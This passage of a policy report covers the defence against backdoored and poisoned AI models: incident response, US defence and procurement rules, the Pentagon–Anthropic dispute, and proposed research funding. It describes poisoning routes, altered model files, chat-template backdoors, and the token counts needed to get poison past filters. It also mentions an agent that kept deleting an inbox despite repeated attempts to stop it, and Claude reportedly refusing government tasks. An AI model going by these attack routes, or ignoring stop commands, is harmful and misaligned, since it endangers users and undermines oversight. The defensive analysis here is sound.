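The practices focus on agents that take significant actions nobody told them to take. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, this definition excludes actions caused by a deliberately backdoored model, because those count as instructed by the attacker. BeyondTrust objects that investigators often can't tell the difference when an incident begins. That's fair, but the first steps in responding are much the same in either case.

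The organisation should first stop the agent, using a control that doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. Mahmood recounts how Summer Yue, who leads alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, tried repeatedly to stop an agent that was deleting her inbox. She finally had to run to her computer to shut it down. Every other agent that uses the same model file should stop as well, since the file may contain the same backdoor. Disconnecting one machine may not be enough. Participants in a NIST workshop noted that an agent can act through many connected services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*

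The next step is to revoke the agent's own credentials and any others it could have read. This can be slow when another company issued them. Lebanon24 describes a leak at OpenCode that exposed keys to users' accounts with AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Only those companies could cancel the keys, at the request of account holders who might not know about the leak. Some users reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night.

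Investigators need the exact model file, so nobody should delete or update it. They also need the harness, chat template, system message, saved notes and logs. With these, they can look at what the agent read just before the suspicious command, test whether it is the trigger, and compare the model file with the developer's original. The incident is still hard to reproduce, because a model can respond differently under similar conditions. A customer who uses a model through an API should immediately ask the supplier to keep the version that was running.

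The review of past actions should go back to the day the organisation installed the model, since the backdoor may have activated before anyone noticed. Reviewers should check the agent's downloads, messages and account changes, and any code it wrote. Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?* reports that the US practices also include a search for anything the agent left behind to regain access. In the invented intrusion, this could be a new account or a scheduled task on any of the 40 servers.

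Finally, the organisation should rebuild the affected systems from versions it has verified. A backup of the model won't help if the backdoor was already in the file when the organisation downloaded it. A fresh copy from the original developer is safer if the comparison shows that a repackager added the backdoor. If the developer's own file contains it, the organisation needs a different model.

Before restarting any agent, the organisation should check that its logging, connection limits and shutdown controls work, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. NIST plans to update its main incident-response guide to cover AI. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that workshop participants warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond. The maintenance agent's script could copy a few kilobytes of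 credentials in seconds, so limits set before the attack would matter more than a quick response.

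## Government rules and the investments proposed

Most of the guidance on limiting what agents can do is voluntary. The binding rules apply mainly to companies that sell AI to the US government, and the rules that deal most directly with tampering are still unfinished.

### What US defence law requires

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the yearly law that sets policy for the US military. The 2026 act became law on 18 December 2025. One section covers how the Defense Department should secure its own AI, and another covers what it should demand from suppliers.

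*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (U.S. Congress, 2025) gave the Department of Defense 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to adopt a security policy for all its AI systems. The policy had to address model tampering, supply-chain attacks, prompt injection and "model serialization attacks", in which malicious code runs when someone opens a model file. The department also had to report to Congress by 31 August on how well its current practices work, including on unauthorised AI software and models from "foreign countries of concern".

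*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires the department to write a security framework and then make contractors follow it. The framework must cover insider threats, data poisoning and tampering, and it must set the strictest requirements for the most capable systems. It applies to companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department, so a contractor that only hosts a downloaded open-weight model would have to comply. But the definition covers AI systems that the department acquires, so it might not cover the contractor in the invented intrusion, because that contractor used its own agent to provide a service.

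Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework and, as Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* points out, required only a progress update by 16 June. No public record seems to show whether the department delivered that update, the section 1512 policy or the August report. After 16 June, Elevate, a consultancy that sells compliance advice, described the framework as still in development in its *AI Framework for CMMC*.

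The department has issued a narrower rule on AI-assisted software. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that since 8 September 2026, developers have had to treat AI-generated code as unverified. A person must approve any AI-generated change to functions that affect security or safety. Teams must also record which models, versions and significant datasets they used. If a coding agent turned out to have a backdoor, that record would help the department find the software the agent had worked on. Human review is less certain to help, because a planted flaw can look like an ordinary mistake.

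### A contractor scheme on hold

Section 1513 directs the department to build on existing schemes where it can, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which requires defence contractors to show that they have put specific security controls in place. CMMC began with a provision in the 2020 NDAA, and the department finalised it nearly five years later, in October 2024. If the AI framework took as long, it would be ready in late 2030.

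The Defense Department suspended part of CMMC on 13 July, according to National Law Review's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements*. That part would have required many contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information to get an outside assessment from 10 November 2026. Contractors must still meet the underlying security requirements, but they mostly assess themselves. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that a task force has since outlined changes to the scheme.

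The government can still penalise contractors that misreport their security. In November 2026 the Justice Department announced a $13 million settlement with the contractors ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace. It had accused them of claiming payment while knowing they did not meet cybersecurity requirements. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) notes that the allegations did not identify any specific attack or data breach. Once AI security requirements are in contracts, the government could likewise act against a supplier that lied about its controls, without having to find a backdoor.

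The 2027 defence act may add a duty to report AI incidents and vulnerabilities. A subcommittee draft from the House Armed Services Committee includes a programme for such reports and a framework for deploying AI models rapidly, which could leave less time for testing. Either provision could change before the act becomes law.

### Civilian agencies, the EU and the UK

The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the US government, has a contract clause for language models that took effect on 19 October 2026. The clause applies when an agency buys a system that will receive or produce government data. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) explains that suppliers must give notice of model changes and security incidents, and disclose modifications made for foreign governments. A supplier remains responsible even if another company controls the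 model. Without these notices, a customer with only API access may not know that the model has changed.

Under a December 2025 White House budget office memo aimed at political bias, a vendor that resells another company's model may also have to disclose its own system messages, fine-tuning and filters. A reseller could add a backdoor through any of these, although a dishonest one could leave it out of the disclosure. The memo doesn't apply to national security systems, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that the Pentagon's own contract language also lets buyers ask about a model's training.

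Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have measures, where appropriate, against attempts to manipulate training data (data poisoning) or pretrained components (model poisoning). The high-risk category includes many systems used in hiring and critical infrastructure, but probably not the invoice agent. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying many of them until as late as December 2027. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models with adequate cybersecurity.

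The UK government published a voluntary code of practice on AI security in January 2025. It asks developers to publish hashes of the model components they share, so that users can check them. It also asks developers to document where their public training data came from, because someone may have poisoned it.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, has said he is concerned about insider threats at AI companies and model poisoning. Mahmood, who cites a CNBC report of Michael's remarks, wants the Pentagon to make protection against poisoning a condition of its AI contracts. But the Pentagon's best-known decision against an AI supplier was about the supplier's own control over its model.

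The department began using Anthropic's Claude models in March 2025 under terms that restricted some uses. By Anthropic's account, the department demanded in September 2025 that the company allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 4 March 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth sent notices designating the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Defence contractors could no longer use its technology in their work for the department.

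The courts have split over the two designations. In August, a federal court in California struck down the designation made under a law that focuses on the risk of an "adversary" compromising a system. The court also found that the department had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law behind it is broader, covering the risk that "any person" could sabotage a product, add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it.

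The government argued that Anthropic could manipulate its own software, but dropped a claim that the company could alter the government's version of Claude after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. It also cited cases in which Claude had reportedly refused government tasks, although Anthropic had later resolved them. The majority concluded that the designation was a response to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and was unrelated to its public statements.

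Anthropic argues that the ruling turns a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. It also says the department bypassed the notice and response the law requires, and that the designation was retaliation. The majority treated the procedural failures as harmless. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The designation remains in force in the meantime, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*.

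Under the majority's reading, the department could exclude a supplier whose model had a backdoor without proving that the supplier meant harm. That would be useful if an outsider or a single employee had planted the backdoor. But the department can also use this power without technical evidence of tampering, so other buyers can learn little from a designation about whether a model is safe.

### Three proposals for public investment

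Three US think tanks have proposed larger programmes. The Institute for Progress (IFP) published its plan in 2025. Two more plans followed in 2026, one by Banerjee and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and one by Mahmood for the America First Policy Institute.

| | IFP | Banerjee and Aarne | Mahmood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main proposal | A programme of attacking and defending teams | Attack exercises, security frameworks, an information-sharing centre and research | Security standards, purchasing conditions and research |
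| Cost | $250 million for a pilot, then billions over several years | No total given | About $50 million a year for research |
| Who would act | A new office under the Defense and Commerce departments | NIST, Homeland Security, intelligence agencies and research agencies | Congress, the Defense Department, NIST, security agencies and research funders |
| Obligations on developers | Partnership instead of regulation | Voluntary at first, possibly mandatory for large federal contractors in year three | Voluntary exercises, but legal minimum standards for all large developers |

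The $250 million pilot would cost as much as five years of Mahmood's research programme. That is about 3.5% of the $7.2 billion the federal government had committed to AI contracts by March 2026.

The new office IFP proposes would have fewer than 200 staff and send about 80% of the work to outside organisations. One team would test whether leading developers' data selection and post-training could let in a backdoor. Another would assess the available defences. IFP wrote that there was no known way to detect or prevent such attacks, but that is no longer true of simple backdoors in open models. A pilot today could start by testing existing scanners against backdoors built to evade them. IFP would judge the pilot partly by how well its poisoning attempts worked, but it sets no target for how many backdoors the defenders should catch.

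Banerjee and Aarne would split the attack exercises because few teams are expert at both breaking into networks and tampering with models. Intelligence agencies would try to reach developers' training data and computers. Private security companies would assume they already had access and try to plant backdoors on test systems. The programme would start with one or two volunteer companies and add two or three more in its second year.

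Both plans are modeled on Eligible Receiver 97, a 1997 US military exercise. A National Security Agency team carried out simulated attacks on military networks using only publicly available tools, and exposed serious weaknesses. The exercise helped lead to what became US Cyber Command.

Banerjee and Aarne are unsure how to test pretraining poisoning this way. Later training might remove the poison, and if it didn't, the developer might have to repeat an extremely expensive training run. Building on the experiment by Hu and colleagues, a developer could partly solve this by running planted documents through its real filters and then training small models from scratch on whatever got through. This would test the filters, although a small model might not react to the poison as a frontier model would.

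Banerjee and Aarne propose NIST frameworks with three levels of protection. The lowest would defend against teams of about ten professionals with up to $1 million. The highest would defend against a state that could assign 1,000 people to an operation for several years and spend close to $1 billion. They would postpone the highest level until the necessary technology exists.

Mahmood relies more on the government's power as a buyer. The defence act already provides a basis for purchasing conditions, but Mahmood identifies two weaknesses: it sets no timetable for the standards, and they would cover only companies that supply the Pentagon. Mahmood therefore wants Congress to impose minimum standards on all large developers within a few months of passing a law. (The brief credits section 1512 with a requirement on contractors that is actually in section 1513.)

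Banerjee and Aarne worry that competition law discourages AI companies from telling one another about attacks, as does Mahmood. Banerjee and Aarne want a legal safe harbour for sharing details of data poisoning, and a centre that brings together developers, data-centre operators and security agencies. Mahmood wants competition authorities to issue guidance that such cooperation is legal. Mahmood also proposes protection for employees who report security problems, which could help against a senior insider whose staff would otherwise be afraid to speak up.

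### What governments have funded so far

IARPA's TrojAI programme is the clearest example of public research on this problem. IFP said it addressed "exactly the right problem" but was too small and too distant from the leading developers. TrojAI's final report left large models and agents for future work. Banerjee and Aarne want a successor in which one team plants backdoors and another tries to find them. It would be one of three new research programmes, and the other two would cover securing developers' infrastructure and controlling untrusted models.

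The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for investment in interpreting models, controlling them and making them resistant to attack. It was a policy plan, so the money had to come from agency budgets or Congress. Mahmood was still asking Congress for dedicated research funding in May 2026, which suggests that funding on the scale IFP wanted did not yet exist.

Two related programmes could produce useful methods, but neither directly replaces TrojAI. In 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced SABER, which is meant to develop teams that attack AI used on the battlefield. The UK AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project the same year, with £15 million for research on aligning and controlling AI.

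### Which routes the proposals would close

The table sets the current rules and the three proposals against the main ways of gaining hidden access.

| Route | Rules so far | Proposals that address it | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | EU duties for high-risk systems; the section 1513 framework, once it exists | All three | No agreed way to test pretraining poisoning at full scale |
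| Altered model files | The section 1512 policy, once it exists | Mainly Banerjee and Aarne, through checks on weights | Hubs and people who repackage models |
| Tools and credentials | Ordinary cybersecurity clauses in defence contracts | Mainly Mahmood, through guidance on access and isolation | Add-on marketplaces and access tokens held by suppliers |
| Activation of an undetected backdoor | Pentagon review of AI-written code | Banerjee and Aarne and Mahmood, through research on monitoring and control | Subtle flaws in code |

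Poisoned data gets the most attention, and improved filters may be a better investment than the usual figures suggest. Banerjee and Aarne start with the 250 documents that created a simple backdoor, which contain about 287,000 tokens by their estimate. They then imagine a model trained on 100 trillion tokens with a filter that removes 99.9% of the poison. The attacker would have to plant 287 million tokens to get enough through, which is still only 0.00029% of the data.

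Hu and colleagues used about 100 million poisoned tokens to create their command backdoor. To get that many past the same filter, an attacker would have to plant 100 billion, or 0.1% of the data. The number needed could be much lower, because nobody has measured the minimum for a model of that size. But a filter that fails to stop a gibberish backdoor might still make a command backdoor impractical.

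The clearest gap in the three proposals is altered files. All three concentrate on the companies that build leading models, and Banerjee and Aarne deliberately exempt less advanced models from their requirements to avoid burdening small developers with costs. This excludes many of the repackaged open-weight models that Lazarus and the chat-template attack target.

Closing part of this gap could be cheap. Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct chat templates. At ten minutes each, one person could read them all in about 520 hours, or three months of full-time work, though someone would have to keep checking new uploads. A public grant could also pay hubs to compare fine-tuned models with their declared originals, or help publishers make compressed copies that others can reproduce exactly. None of the three proposals makes closing this gap a priority.

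The proposals also barely cover add-on marketplaces or access tokens held by other companies, even though the best-documented incidents came through them. Mahmood's guidance would limit what an agent could do with a malicious tool, but it would not have protected the tokens that an intruder stole from Drift's systems. The reporting programme in the draft 2027 act might warn defence users about such thefts sooner, depending on which suppliers it covers.

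### Whether markets underinvest in integrity

Banerjee and Aarne argue that market incentives alone are unlikely to produce enough investment in integrity. Customers notice an outage, but they usually can't tell whether someone has tampered with the model.

The economist George Akerlof described a similar problem with used cars in 1970. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one won't pay extra for a good one, so sellers have less reason to offer it. Likewise, customers may not pay more for a model from an AI developer that spends heavily on preventing backdoors, because a competitor can make the same promises without doing the work.

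Reputation gives developers an incentive in the other direction, as Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge. A developer would probably lose many customers if it turned out to have sold a backdoored model. The strength of this incentive depends on how likely someone is to find the backdoor.

Better detection gives developers a stronger financial reason to prevent backdoors, even if they never run a detector themselves. Suppose a developer can spend $10 million to reduce the chance of a backdoor from 2% to 1%, and a discovered backdoor would cost it $2 billion in lost business. If every backdoor were discovered, the spending would avoid an expected loss of $20 million, twice what it cost. If only one in four were discovered, it would avoid an expected loss of $5 million, and the developer would save money by doing nothing. Customers would bear much of the harm from the undiscovered backdoors.

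Mahmood gives two other reasons for underinvestment. One is that research on reliability benefits every developer, so each has a reason to let others pay for it. The other is that a company that pays for strong controls when its competitors don't has less to spend on improving its models. IFP makes a similar point about the race between developers and adds that they have too few experts to each build their own tools.

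Public funding helps with research that benefits everyone, but it doesn't make developers use the results. Common standards reduce the disadvantage a company faces when it is the only one paying for security measures. Independent audits and attestation help buyers tell careful suppliers from careless ones, if the audits check something an attacker can't easily fake.

The evidence suggests underinvestment but is incomplete. Companies do pay for some of this work. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, Microsoft built a backdoor scanner and published Lazarus, and Anthropic researchers have studied how poison survives training. But publishers still leave out basic records for compressed models, even though keeping them would cost little. Nobody seems to have measured how much developers spend on integrity or how much would be enough, so the case for some public funding is stronger than the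 case for any particular amount.

### The cost of rules, and the case for access controls first

CMMC shows how expensive security rules can become. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) puts the cost of compliance for small businesses at over $7 billion, and reports that government research suggested the scheme would drive many companies out of defence work. In MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*, the head of a five-person company says he was quoted just under $200,000, or almost $40,000 per employee, to prepare for and pass an assessment.

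He wanted the department to mark sensitive information more clearly so that fewer companies would need the expensive checks, but he did not ask for weaker security. An AI framework could likewise base its requirements on what an agent can access. A small supplier would need very few controls if its agent only drafted public brochures, but strict ones if the agent had administrator rights on defence servers, even if it used a small open-weight model.

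Section 1513 partly allows for this. It requires the department to tailor its rules to each contractor's task and to weigh the security benefits against any slowdown in AI development. But a strict cost-benefit test could favour doing nothing about backdoors, because it could count the visible costs of compliance and miss the damage from undiscovered backdoors.

In IT Brew, David Soto of the security company Trellix describes the government's efforts as "barely starting". He recommends applying basic security practices to agents and adapting existing regulations to cover them, which could be faster than creating separate rules.

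The known real attacks, which mostly used stolen credentials and malicious add-ons, support this order. Limiting an agent's permissions and network connections also helps against several kinds of attack, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Companies that pay for these controls get most of the benefit themselves, so the controls need less public support than research does.

An organisation should spend its own security budget first on access controls, but these can't stop a backdoor that works within an agent's permissions, such as one that makes the agent give an analyst bad advice. Public research money should therefore go mainly to detection, monitoring and verifiable records, which individual buyers have little reason to fund.
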